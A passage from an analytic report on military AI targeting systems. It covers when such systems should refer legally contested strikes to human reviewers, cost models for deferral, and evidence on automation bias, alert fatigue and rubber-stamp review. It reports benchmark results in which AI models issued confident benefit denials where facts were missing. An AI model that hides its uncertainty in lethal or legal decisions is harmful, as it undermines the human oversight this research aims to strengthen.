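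American policy settles little of this. The Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". That phrase has lacked a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft law that would define it. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control, and the system would have to keep records of its target-selection data and logic. None of these requirements would make a system refer the matter to a human when legal authorities disagree.

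### What makes the system ask

The simplest rule is to refer a case to a human whenever the readings consulted conflict. Under this rule, the system would refer an attack on a man who builds bombs for storage, but not an attack on a man building one for tonight's ambush, because both readings allow the second attack. The rule can miss a dispute if the search for readings is incomplete. Nanda and colleagues therefore include a warning that the search is incomplete among their three proposed outputs, along with a settled answer and a statement of competing obligations.

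In one worked example, a research consortium collects genetic material from sea life, partly inside a coastal state's waters and partly beyond any state's jurisdiction, using an Indigenous community's traditional knowledge. A company later turns the published data into a product. The system states the settled law, such as the duty to give notice before collecting. Whether the community should share in the benefits is contested, because the treaty that protects its knowledge doesn't apply beyond national jurisdiction, and the treaty that covers areas beyond it doesn't settle how the two relate. On this question, the system sets out the obligations under both treaties and marks the issue as unresolved.

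Nanda and colleagues argue that referring disagreements to a human makes human oversight real, because a reviewer who receives every answer in the same confident tone has no principled way to choose which ones to check.

The bomb-maker's case needs a fourth output, for missing facts as opposed to missing law.

| Situation | What the system should report | Who can help |
|---|---|---|
| The device is for tonight's ambush | Settled: lawful on both readings | The commander, who may still decline |
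| He is building for the shelf | Competing: the US reading permits an attack, the ICRC reading forbids it | A legal adviser |
| A passage in the Manual cites another that the system hasn't found | Incomplete: some law may be missing | Whoever maintains the store of readings |
| Nobody knows what the device is for | Inconclusive: a fact is missing | An intelligence analyst |

A system that sent all four to the same lawyer would waste a good deal of that lawyer's time.

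### Whether AI systems know when to stop

These outputs are useful only if a system picks the right one. Afane, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI systems do so when facts are missing, in *Learning When Not to Decide*. Working with Colorado's labour department, they wrote 250 questions on the state's unemployment benefit rules. In 139, they withheld one to four facts needed for the decision, so the right answer was "inconclusive". They gave four AI systems the same statutes and official guidance with a standard prompt, then retested three with explicit instructions to withhold a decision when critical information was missing.

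| System | Complete cases, standard prompt | Inconclusive cases, standard prompt | Complete cases, instructed | Inconclusive cases, instructed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 8% | 90% | 44% |
| Gemini 3 | 90% | 15% | 88% | 65% |
| GPT 5.2 | 85% | 30% | 68% | 90% |
| NotebookLM | 90% | 8% | – | – |

With the standard prompt, the four systems averaged 15 percent on the inconclusive cases. Sonnet 4.5 wrongly denied benefits in 94 of the 139, although none of those cases contained a disqualifying fact. These results were partly due to the prompt, which asked for a "clear determination". The instructions made GPT 5.2 much better at stopping, but noticeably worse at deciding cases when it had enough facts.

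Afane and colleagues got a better balance with SPEC, a method that splits the job among three AI agents. The first lists what the law requires, the second checks each item against the facts, and the third reviews the result and can overrule it. SPEC scored 89 percent on both kinds of case. When the researchers merged the reviewer into the checking agent, the score on inconclusive cases fell to 70 percent.

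How much of this applies to targeting is uncertain. The researchers created gaps by deleting facts from complete stories, and the gaps in real intelligence are messier. Newer models may also do better without help. More importantly, the test covered missing facts, not disputed law. To detect a legal dispute, SPEC would need a separate checklist for each authority.

### When asking is worth the cost

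Even if a system detects contested cases perfectly, some of them may not deserve a human's time. Statisticians have a rule for deciding which cases to refer, usually named after C. K. Chow, who analysed it in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). A machine that reads handwriting, for example, can guess at a smudged letter or pass it to a clerk. Under Chow's rule, it passes the letter on when the expected loss from guessing is greater than the loss from asking.

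*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the version for two possible answers. Let p be the probability that an attack is lawful, and let c be the cost of asking, as a fraction of the cost of a mistake:

- if p > 1 − c, answer "lawful"
- if c ≤ p ≤ 1 − c, ask
- if p < c, answer "unlawful"

When c is 0.2, the system answers without asking a human only if p is above 0.8 or below 0.2. A p of 0.88 leads to the same decision as a p of 0.96, so p needs a precise estimate only near the two thresholds. The American reading of the bomb-maker's case has a credence of 0.6, so the system would ask a human.

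This version treats both mistakes as equally bad and folds the human's own errors into the cost of asking. The general principle is that asking pays when the expected gain from a better decision exceeds the cost. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) states the same condition for a program that pays fees to outside experts. For the bomb-maker, keep the earlier values of 10 for a lawful strike, −20 for an unlawful one and 0 for holding fire. Suppose that asking costs 2, and that the human gives the right answer with probability a, whichever reading is correct. Referral is then worth

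(0.6 × a × 10) + (0.4 × (1 − a) × −20) − 2 = 14a − 10

If the human is right 80 percent of the time, referral has an expected value of 1.2, which is better than striking (−2) or holding fire (0). If the human is right less than about 71 percent of the time, referral is worse than holding fire. At 50 percent, its expected value is −3.

The answer also depends on the credence in the narrow reading. With the human still right 80 percent of the time:

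| Credence in the narrow reading | Strike | Ask | Hold fire | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7 | 4.8 | 0 | Strike |
| 0.2 | 4 | 3.6 | 0 | Strike |
| 0.3 | 1 | 2.4 | 0 | Ask |
| 0.4 | −2 | 1.2 | 0 | Ask |
| 0.5 | −5 | 0 | 0 | Ask or hold fire |
| 0.6 | −8 | −1.2 | 0 | Hold fire |

Asking is best between about 0.22 and 0.5. That is almost exactly the range an honest lawyer might give for the bomb-maker.

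Adding another option can make asking pointless. Destroying the empty workshop is worth 7 on either reading. With perfect advice, the system would choose the strike when it was lawful and the workshop when it wasn't, for an expected value of 8.8. Asking for that advice subtracts 2, leaving 6.8, so the system should destroy the workshop without asking the lawyer.

Two of the inputs, the credence and the 80 percent, are unreliable. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when probabilities such as the credence contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for each class of answer. A targeting system should probably demand more certainty for "lawful" than for "unlawful" anyway, because wrongly answering "lawful" is much worse. Nobody can check the 80 percent without knowing the correct answers. A military could measure something related, such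 as how often an officer's quick answer matches the one that senior government lawyers reach after a week's work, but that would measure agreement with the government rather than correctness.

### Who answers, and what they see

The system might refer the question to the operator, the commander who orders the strike, or a legal adviser. Article 82 of Additional Protocol I requires states to make legal advisers available to commanders, and the commander usually decides after hearing the lawyer's advice. The Department of Defense's directive likewise places judgment over the use of force with commanders and operators.

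An American military lawyer asked to settle a legal disagreement will apply the Manual, so the answer is predictable. By the system's own credence, a lawyer who always says "lawful" is right in 60 percent of such cases, yet asking is worth −4, because it leads to the same strike as before and subtracts a further 2. An ICRC lawyer would just as predictably say "unlawful". Referral to a lawyer is useful when the lawyer can question the facts, suggest an alternative such as the empty workshop, or advise the state not to rely on a disputed reading this time. Whether to rely on that reading is a policy decision for a commander or someone more senior.

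Which person to ask also depends on what information they will be given. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) analyses systems that choose an expert and a source of advice together, and shows that a weaker expert can become the better choice if the advice helps enough to cover its cost. Suppose an operator costs 1 to ask and is right 65 percent of the time, so that asking is worth 0.1. If a short legal brief costs 0.5 to prepare and raises the operator's accuracy to 80 percent, asking is worth 1.7, compared with 1.2 for an unaided lawyer who costs 2.

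In the bomb-maker case, a useful brief would fit on one page. It would set the two readings side by side, show that they differ on the causal test, identify the fact that could settle the dispute (what the device is for), and list the options both readings allow. It is less clear whether the brief should also recommend an answer, given the experiments on automation bias. Afane and colleagues note earlier research in which people could catch and override a machine's mistakes, but only when it signalled its uncertainty clearly. This counts against displaying a one-word answer with no indication of uncertainty.

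### How long they have, and what happens if nobody answers

How long the human has to decide should depend on the target. The bomb-maker has worked at the same bench for weeks, so a lawyer can take a day to review his file, while a moving truck may leave only minutes. Australia's strikes on the Islamic State showed that fast answers are possible, but the officer who cleared them was applying one state's settled rules. A dispute between authorities is poorly suited to a ten-minute decision.

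If time runs out, the system takes its default action, so the choice of default can determine whether it should ask at all. Suppose a quarter of referrals get no answer, the credence is 0.4, and the human is right 80 percent of the time. Asking is then worth 0.4 if the default is to hold fire, but −0.1 if the default is to strike, in which case the system would do better never to ask.

Holding fire is the natural default for contested cases, and the system can still keep watching or propose an option that every reading permits. Similarly, under the directive, a weapon that cannot finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended must break it off or get more input from an operator before continuing. The main argument for firing by default is self-defence, since a ship's crew can't wait for a lawyer while a missile approaches. But the authorities don't disagree about incoming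 missiles, so that case would rarely trigger a referral.

If the system holds fire by default, an officer can block a proposed strike by ignoring the proposal. Some officers would find that more comfortable than signing a refusal, and the military would never learn whether they had objected to the strike or been unavailable.

The record of a referral should distinguish a refusal from a failure to reply. It should also include the facts the system had, each legal reading and its date, the output, the name of the person who decided, and their reasons. Dates matter because a strike that looks wrong under today's Manual may have complied with last year's. The Senate committee's draft would add a central repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, and a referral that reached an officer after the strike would belong there. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*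 (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that legal scholars at the Cambridge workshop discussed ways to record an AI agent's reasoning, because without knowing the grounds for a decision, courts can't easily assign liability and victims can't easily contest it.

### A weapon that has lost contact

Referring a disagreement to a human works only if the system can reach one. According to War on the Rocks, the US military is preparing for possible combat in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications, which makes autonomous weapons more attractive to it. The article responds to worries about oversight by arguing that humans exercise their judgment when they authorise the weapon, before sending it out.

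That may be enough for an ordinary attack on warships. But suppose a drone is sent to attack tanker trucks that fuel an armed group's vehicles. It loses contact, then finds tankers taking oil to a commercial buyer, whose payments the group will use for wages. This raises again the dispute over whether oil that only pays for a war may be attacked. The drone can't ask anyone, so it will take the default action, which was chosen by whoever activated it, perhaps without realizing it.

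Under the 2012 version of the directive, which the Department of Defense replaced in 2023, a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform that lost contact could attack only targets an authorised operator had already selected. A fully autonomous weapon selects its own targets, so it can't follow that rule and remain autonomous. A narrower restriction would suit it better. Once out of contact, it could attack only targets that every reading consulted allows. The drone could still hit a tanker refuelling the group's trucks, but would have to leave the commercial convoy alone. The 2023 directive's instruction to break off or get more input supports this restriction, because a weapon that can't get input can only break off.

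### A thousand nominations a day

Suppose a decision-support system nominates 1,000 targets a day, of which 50 are legally contested. If it flags 90 percent of the contested cases and wrongly flags 10 percent of the settled ones, which is close to SPEC's error rate on benefits, it refers 140 cases (45 contested and 95 settled) and misses 5 contested ones. If a lawyer spends 15 minutes on each referral, the day's referrals take 35 hours, or four lawyers working ten-hour shifts. Sending every nomination to a lawyer would take 250 hours, or 25 lawyers.

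Two thirds of the referred cases are false alarms. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 10 percent to 2 percent would reduce the referrals to 64 a day and the work to 16 hours, which two lawyers could manage. At the 10 percent rate, two lawyers would clear 80 cases a day and leave 60, so 420 cases would be waiting after a week.

Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, extend Chow's idea to this situation. In their model, the drawbacks of asking include the delay that each new case imposes on later cases, so a system asks less as the queue grows. They tested the method on mathematics and medical questions. On the medical questions, accounting for the queue made no difference when the experts kept up, but became essential when they fell behind.

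In targeting, that sensible policy is alarming because a shortage of lawyers would produce more unreviewed attacks. At a credence of 0.4 in the narrow reading, the system holds fire if the burden of asking exceeds 3.2, which is safe enough. At a credence of 0.3, striking without advice has a value of 1, so the system strikes without asking if the burden exceeds 3.4. A designer should therefore allow the system to hold fire because of a backlog, but never to strike because of one.

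Saketos and colleagues also identify a problem with learning from referrals. The system receives feedback only on the cases it refers. If it becomes confident too early, it stops referring cases and never receives the feedback that would have corrected it, so their algorithm starts with a low estimate of its own reliability. They assume that the experts are always right, which no one can assume about contested law, but the same problem arises there. A military could reduce it by sending lawyers a random sample of the nominations that the system classified as settled.

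These numbers help answer the objection that constant consultation removes the benefit of automation. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that AI agents in general should probably consult lawyers sometimes, but that having to do so at every legal question would make them far less efficient. This is a good argument against 25 lawyers but a much weaker one against two or four, particularly since a human already has to approve each strike that a decision-support system recommends.

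A system that weighs the burden of asking also does not have to ask constantly. *Learning-to-Defer in Non-Stationary Time Series via Switching State-Space Models* (2026) measured this with a forecasting program that could consult outside experts for a fee. With no fee, the program consulted them every time. It consulted them 75.3 percent of the time at a fee of 0.4, 39.9 percent at 1.6, 13.7 percent at 3.2, and not at all at 6.4, when always asking would have cost more than twice as much as never asking. Many of the 45 contested nominations would also raise the same few questions, which a government could answer before the mission. The objection does hold when a decision must be made within seconds.

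### Whose decision it is

In the arithmetic, the reason to refer a case to a human is to get a better answer. Some people would want a human to decide even if the answers were no better, because they think the decision belongs to a person. These two reasons can conflict. If the officer is right only 65 percent of the time, referring the bomb-maker's case is worth −0.9, and a government that refers it anyway gives up 0.9 per case to keep the decision in human hands. The government may find that loss acceptable, but it should know about it.

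In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) give the most developed argument for accepting the drawbacks of leaving the decision to a human. They object to autonomous weapons even on the assumption that these could follow international humanitarian law (IHL) at least as well as soldiers do. IHL permits attacks on lawful targets but never requires them, so a soldier can always decline. George Orwell, fighting in Spain, did not shoot at an enemy who was running half-dressed along a trench and holding up his trousers. A weapon that attacks whenever the law allows would remove that possibility, and force that is now used selectively could come to be used as fully as the law permits. Shany and Shereshevsky base their case on the soldier's freedom to choose, even on a whim. Their argument therefore avoids the usual reply to arguments from compassion, which is that soldiers also feel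 anger and the desire for revenge.

They attach two caveats. Human choice could give way if the weapons greatly reduced suffering, and the argument would weaken if engineers built weapons that held back as people sometimes do. With the second caveat, they seem to concede more than they acknowledge. A state can already write restraint into its rules of engagement, and a system that obeyed the strictest reading would spare many people whom American law allows it to kill. They reply, correctly, that such restraint is scripted in advance, but the bomb-maker would probably still prefer it to a small chance of spontaneous mercy.

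They acknowledge that the argument doesn't transfer neatly to decision-support systems. An officer who follows a machine's recommendation could still have refused it, and they treat this formal ability to refuse as enough to preserve human agency, much as criminal law holds soldiers responsible for what they do under pressure. But an officer who approved a nomination every few seconds would also have that ability, so anyone who wants escalation to involve actual thought needs a different argument.

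Another limit of their argument is that it supports only a human's freedom to spare someone whom the law allows a soldier to kill. Escalation also lets the officer authorise a strike that the system would otherwise have withheld because the ICRC's reading forbids it, and Orwell's story does not support that power. If mercy were the only reason for involving a human, the system could hold fire in every contested case and refer only the strikes that all readings permit.

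A better reason to refer the legal question is that the state will have to answer for whichever reading it acts on, so someone entitled to commit the state should choose it. Nanda and colleagues similarly hold that human legal actors should choose between readings and that software shouldn't do it silently. But an operator on a night shift has no authority to decide how the United States interprets direct participation in hostilities. That choice belongs with a minister or a senior legal office. The officer who receives the bomb-maker's file is still free to hold fire, as Orwell did.

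## How well people decide the cases referred to them

On the earlier figures, referring the bomb-maker's case is better than holding fire only if the human who answers is right more than about 71 percent of the time. Nobody seems to have measured how often people answer such questions correctly, but psychologists have studied the errors people make when a machine advises them. Automation bias is following the machine's advice when it is wrong, or failing to act because it gave no warning, and algorithm aversion is rejecting its advice when it is right.

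Trusting a machine too much and trusting it too little have both killed people. In two accidents in 2003, Patriot air-defence systems mistook friendly aircraft for enemy missiles, and three people died. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes this partly to an established practice of relying on the automated settings. In 1988 the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification. So distrusting a machine isn't always the cautious choice. If a system withholds a strike on the bomb-maker, an officer who distrusts it may overrule it and attack.

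### The West Point experiment

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022. To make the groups similar, they kept only members of the public who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's, using the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did five easy rounds and five hard ones, with 7 or 10 seconds to look. They gave an answer, received a recommendation from a supposed AI or human analyst, and could then change their answer. The advice was randomly right or wrong. In some rounds, participants learned that their team couldn't reach them, and they received no advice.

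The main results concern AI advice in the easy rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Trials analysed | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of all these trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Rejected correct advice, as a share of all these trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Estimated chance of following advice that was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

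The first and last measures of automation bias differ because they have different denominators. The 3.9 percent is a share of all 516 trials, including those in which the AI was right. The 8.3 percent comes from a regression on the 870 trials, across both groups, in which the AI was wrong, and it adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and trust in AI. About half the advice was wrong, so counting only those trials roughly doubles the rate. The 8.3 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.4 to 12.1, is more useful to a commander who wants to know how often an officer will follow a bad recommendation.

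The figure for rejected advice is harder to trust. Kahn and colleagues recorded a rejection when the AI was right and the participant didn't switch. They say they limited the analysis to cases where the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but they appear to have included nearly every easy round with AI advice. With five easy rounds each and AI advice in 44 percent of them, 236 cadets would produce about 519 trials, almost exactly the number analysed. The 44.4 percent rejection rate therefore probably counts many cadets as averse to AI advice when they had only kept a correct first answer.

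The cadets' lower rate of automation bias seems more reliable, though its cause is unclear. Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training helped, but they couldn't test this directly, and participants' measured background in AI did not predict whether they followed wrong advice. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training is probably not representative of the average military.

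Cadets switched their answers almost twice as often when told that the adviser had undergone extensive testing (8.5 percent) as when told that it was still in testing (4.6 percent). Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, which it would be outside the laboratory if the label were accurate. In the experiment, however, chance decided whether either adviser was right, so the label was unrelated to the adviser's accuracy.

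The experiment could not measure people's failure to act when they receive no warning, which is its biggest limitation for this report. In the rounds without advice, participants gave one answer and moved on.

### Deference in earlier experiments

The public sample came from Horowitz and Kahn's earlier study of 9,000 adults. People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew the most. A short introductory course might therefore leave an officer overconfident in the system.

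*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two simulated drone-strike experiments in which people deferred far more. Participants saw eight images, each marked with an enemy or civilian symbol and shown for 650 milliseconds. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot that had told them it could make mistakes agreed or disagreed with their answer at random, and they then decided whether to fire a missile.

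When the AI disagreed with them, participants reversed their identification 58.3 percent of the time in the first experiment, which had 135 people, and 67.3 percent in the second, which had 423. Their accuracy in these cases fell from 72.1 to 53.8 percent in the first experiment and from 65.0 to 41.3 percent in the second. They were less willing to reverse when they had first identified civilians, so they seem to have taken the task seriously.

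Australian cadets showed almost the opposite pattern. *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* (Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues) reports an experiment in which 81 officer cadets watched filmed encounters and decided whether to shoot under given rules of engagement. Some clips carried labels that imitated an AI identifying objects, and some of these were wrong. Neither correct nor incorrect labels made a statistically significant difference to the cadets' decisions. The cadets had been warned that labels could be wrong, and they could see whether someone was holding a rifle or a camera.

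Much of the difference may come from what people could check for themselves. The Australians could look at the weapon, and the West Point cadets could compare the aircraft with a guide. Holbrook and colleagues' participants had only a fading memory, and those who gave in to the robot had been less confident to begin with. An officer with the bomb-maker's file is in between, because the officer can read both legal texts but can't look up which one is correct.

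### Serving personnel

The largest military study suggests that personnel are averse to relying on AI. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky built a replica of a real targeting system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the system, especially if many civilians might die. The gap disappeared when the information was more detailed. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias but cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

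The result is good evidence that soldiers do not automatically trust a machine more than a colleague, but weaker evidence that they review recommendations well. Someone who approved nearly every recommendation from both sources would show no preference for the machine and would still be a poor safeguard.

Senior American officers also have reservations about AI. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges. They trusted AI less when it was fully autonomous or when its use killed many civilians, and more when it was precise and subject to international regulation. But the survey measured attitudes towards hypothetical systems, and an officer who holds these views can still approve a bad nomination when tired.

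There appears to be no published experiment on how military legal advisers respond to AI advice, although they are the most likely to receive a contested case.

### From aircraft to legal questions

Identifying an aircraft is a poor model of legal judgment because contested cases, unlike aircraft identifications, have no agreed answer. Researchers therefore can't measure automation bias or algorithm aversion in those cases in the usual way. The visual experiments are more informative about the factual questions in the file, such as whether the man in the video is carrying a finished device.

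Medicine is a closer comparison because doctors use years of training to interpret ambiguous evidence. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were right, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers were accurate 79.7 percent of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 percent. An officer who has watched a system handle a hundred tanks correctly may likewise accept a wrong suggestion about the bomb-maker.

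*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching* reported smaller effects, with wrong AI feedback on X-rays lowering accuracy by 4.8 percentage points overall and 9.6 among students.

These are still visual tasks, and the evidence on written advice is mixed. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which a language model's wrong advice swayed physicians' diagnostic reasoning. But in *Algorithm Perception When Using Threat Intelligence in Vulnerability Risk Assessment*, 57 computer science students assessed written recommendations about cyber threats and disagreed with them more often when they thought an AI had produced them. These findings don't justify assuming that lawyers will tend to accept an AI's advice or tend to reject it.

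A useful experiment would be to give military lawyers the bomb-maker's file and vary only the system's recommendation. If the lawyers' answers changed with the recommendation, the system would be influencing them, whichever reading of the law is correct.

### Too many warnings

Clinicians often override automated drug-safety alerts. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found override rates of 49 to 96 percent. Karen Nanji and colleagues later examined about 157,000 medication alerts in outpatient care and found that clinicians overrode roughly half. About half of the overrides they reviewed were appropriate, so a high override rate partly reflects bad alerts.

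Lawyers could easily develop the same habit with contested nominations. In the earlier example, a system refers 140 cases a day, of which 95 are false alarms and 45 are contested. If a lawyer treated these cases as clinicians treat drug alerts and approved 49 to 96 percent of them without reading them, between 22 and 43 of the contested cases would go through as if the law were settled.

Repetition probably makes this worse. Jessica Ancker and colleagues found in 2017 that clinicians became less likely to accept reminders as they received more per visit and as more of the reminders were repeats. A lawyer who has read "US and ICRC readings differ on causation" thirty times that day is unlikely to read it closely again, which is another reason for a government to settle recurring questions beforehand.

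In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, tired participants searching for undersea threats became more confident in their false alarms. A reviewer at the end of a ten-hour shift may therefore not notice that their judgment has got worse.

### When no warning appears

Flagging contested nominations also affects how people read the rest, because an officer may reasonably infer that an unflagged nomination is settled. In the earlier example, this is true of all but 5 of the 860 unflagged nominations, but the officer is least likely to examine unflagged nominations, including those five.

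Whether this matters depends on how good the detector is. Suppose a lawyer without one would spot 60 percent of the 50 contested cases and miss 20. A detector that catches 90 percent misses only 5, so the lawyer does better with it even if they stop reading unflagged files. But if the detector has to find two database entries for each case and finds both only 28 percent of the time, as in the earlier retrieval example, it misses 36. A lawyer who read only the flagged files would then miss more contested cases than one with no detector.

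The military experiments provide no direct evidence about how people respond when a system raises no flag, but Holbrook and colleagues' results offer a hint. When the robot agreed with participants, their confidence rose by about 16 percentage points, although its agreement was random. A missing flag could reassure an officer in much the same way. Reliability may also make people less watchful. David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, whose 2016 review Kahn and colleagues cite, found more automation errors when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

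A blank space or a green tick is therefore a bad way to present an unflagged nomination. It would be better to list the readings the system checked and their dates, so that an officer can see if one, such as the Israeli judgment, was left out.

### How the screen can steer an answer

The layout of the file can also influence reviewers. Showing the American reading first and the ICRC's in a collapsed box underneath makes the American reading look more authoritative. If "approve" is already selected on the form, an inattentive reviewer can approve an attack just by submitting it. Checking the text for accuracy won't reveal these effects, because they can occur even when every statement in the file is true.

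Numbers can also influence people's decisions. *Automation bias in teachers' evaluation of student writing* discusses how a figure such as "AI content: 87%" can look authoritative and anchor a teacher's judgment before they have read the essay closely. A credence of 0.6 could have the same effect on an officer, even if a lawyer had picked it from a range of 0.5 to 0.8.

Legal training does not remove this weakness. In a 2006 experiment by Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack, German legal professionals rolled loaded dice before choosing a sentence for a shoplifter. Those who rolled a high number chose about eight months on average, compared with about five for those who rolled a low one.

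Designers can vary which reading appears first, preselect no answer, and show the system's credence in each reading only after the officer has recorded a view. They could then compare approval rates according to which reading came first. A large difference would mean that the order of the readings was influencing some decisions.

### A reviewer who approves nearly everything

The earlier calculation assumed a human who is right equally often whether the strike is lawful or unlawful. A reviewer who approves 95 percent of cases regardless of what is in the file is quite different. With a credence of 0.4 in the narrow reading, referral to this reviewer is worth

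0.95 × [(0.6 × 10) + (0.4 × −20)] − 2 = −3.9

That is worse than holding fire, worth 0, and worse than letting the system strike without asking, worth −2.

A single accuracy figure can hide this. In the table below, the reluctant reviewer's accuracy is below the 71 percent threshold, but asking them is still worthwhile because they rarely approve an unlawful strike.

| Reviewer | Approves if lawful | Approves if unlawful | Right overall | Value of asking |
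|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even-handed | 80% | 20% | 80% | 1.2 |
| Reluctant | 50% | 5% | 68% | 0.6 |
| Rubber stamp | 95% | 95% | 59% | −3.9 |

Asking a reviewer who approves 95 percent of lawful strikes would be better than holding fire only if the reviewer also refused more than about 54 percent of unlawful ones. The ranking depends on the chosen values. If missed lawful strikes lead to more deaths than the figures assume, the reluctant reviewer looks worse.

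Sources disagree about whether real reviewers behave like this. The Israeli study, as quoted in a reader's comment on Schneier on Security, mentions reports that operators of Lavender, an Israeli targeting system, approved some suggestions in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong. They say the system's use instead reflected the confidence levels that Israeli commanders had accepted. If so, the problem lay in the orders, and more attentive operators would not have fixed it.

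An article from the Modern War Institute at West Point argues that last-minute human overrides are the least reliable way to correct an algorithm's errors, because people have little time and incomplete information. The argument is less persuasive in the bomb-maker case, where the decision can wait until morning.

### Exposure under each rule

Under all three rules, a human decides whether to approve each strike that a decision-support system recommends. The rules differ in how many contested cases reach that person. This example uses the same 1,000 nominations, with 50 contested cases, 45 of which the detector catches. It assumes that every contested case resembles the bomb-maker's, that the only options are to strike or hold fire, and that the reviewer approves 95 percent of the cases they are shown.

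| Rule | Contested strikes approved per day |
|---|---|
| Strictest reading | About 5 |
| Credence-weighted, with 0.4 in the narrow reading | About 5 |
| Credence-weighted, with 0.3 in the narrow reading | About 48 |
| Escalation | About 48 |

Escalation is the most exposed to the reviewer's mistakes because it sends the reviewer all 45 detected cases. The strictest-reading rule sends only the five that the detector missed. The credence-weighted rule can do either, and a small change in one lawyer's estimate is enough to switch it.

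The strictest-reading rule keeps this advantage only if officers can't easily override it. If a commander can dismiss a block with a click, frequent blocks become another stream of warnings, and commanders averse to the system's advice will attack people whom the blocks would have protected. The credence-weighted rule is vulnerable earlier, when lawyers set the credence. If a number on a form influences them, their mistake affects every strike that depends on that credence.

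Officers' aversion to positive recommendations from the system matters less when comparing the rules, because an officer who distrusts the system's identification of a tank may reject a lawful strike under any of them.

### What might help

Asking people to commit to an answer before they see the advice isn't enough. Holbrook and colleagues' participants did this and still reversed themselves most of the time when the robot disagreed. Holbrook and colleagues also cite work by Buçinca and colleagues on "cognitive forcing", which makes people think before accepting advice and reduced overtrust in a task about planning healthy meals. Having an officer write down which fact would change their answer might work better than asking only for a yes or no, though nobody seems to have tested this on targeting.

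Warnings that a machine can be wrong have had mixed results. They may be one reason the Australian cadets ignored the labels, including the correct ones, but the robot's statement that it could be wrong did little to protect the participants in Holbrook and colleagues' study.

More information removed the aversion in the Israeli experiments, and the abstract also reports more thoughtful evaluation. That is promising, but approving more strikes is an improvement only if the extra strikes are lawful. A 2025 review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that the most effective designs encourage people to check advice for themselves, while simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust. In the bomb-maker case, this favours showing the surveillance and the two legal tests over a paragraph explaining why the system is confident.

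Experience helps somewhat. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, automation bias and harmful aversion were lowest among clinicians with at least 11 years of practice. But very experienced radiologists still lost much of their accuracy when the supposed AI's suggestions were wrong, so assigning senior officers to the queue would not fully solve the problem.

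A military could also add test files to the queue, some plainly lawful and some plainly unlawful, such as an attack on a working hospital with no military use. Airport security tests its screeners in a similar way, by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of luggage. If a reviewer approved the attack on the hospital, the military would know that the reviews had become a formality. The test files would have to stay inside the review software, with no connection to any weapon.

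## What legal restraint costs in military effectiveness

A military that holds back from attacking the bomb-maker gives up a target and may lose time while someone decides. His bombs may later kill its own soldiers, and allies may object to the way it treats him. Each rule has a different mix of these disadvantages.

| Cost | Strictest reading | Credence-weighted | Escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets forgone | Every contested case the system detects | Contested cases above the break-even credence | Cases the human refuses or never answers |
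| Delay | Almost none | Almost none | Every referral |
| Risk to own forces | From everyone the rule spares | The same, though it usually spares fewer people | From people spared, and from those who act while the question waits |
| Friction with allies | With allies who want the strike | With allies on either side who dispute the numbers | With allies waiting for an answer |

In the earlier example of 1,000 nominations a day, the military gives up the 45 contested strikes that the detector catches, or 4.5 percent of the total, under the strictest-reading rule. The military loss could be larger, because skilled bomb-makers are hard to replace, or smaller, because a commander can still capture them or destroy their workshops.

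No military appears to have published a field trial of any of these rules. The best evidence comes from human forces that restrained themselves more than the law required, especially in Afghanistan.

### Civilian deaths after the 2009 directive

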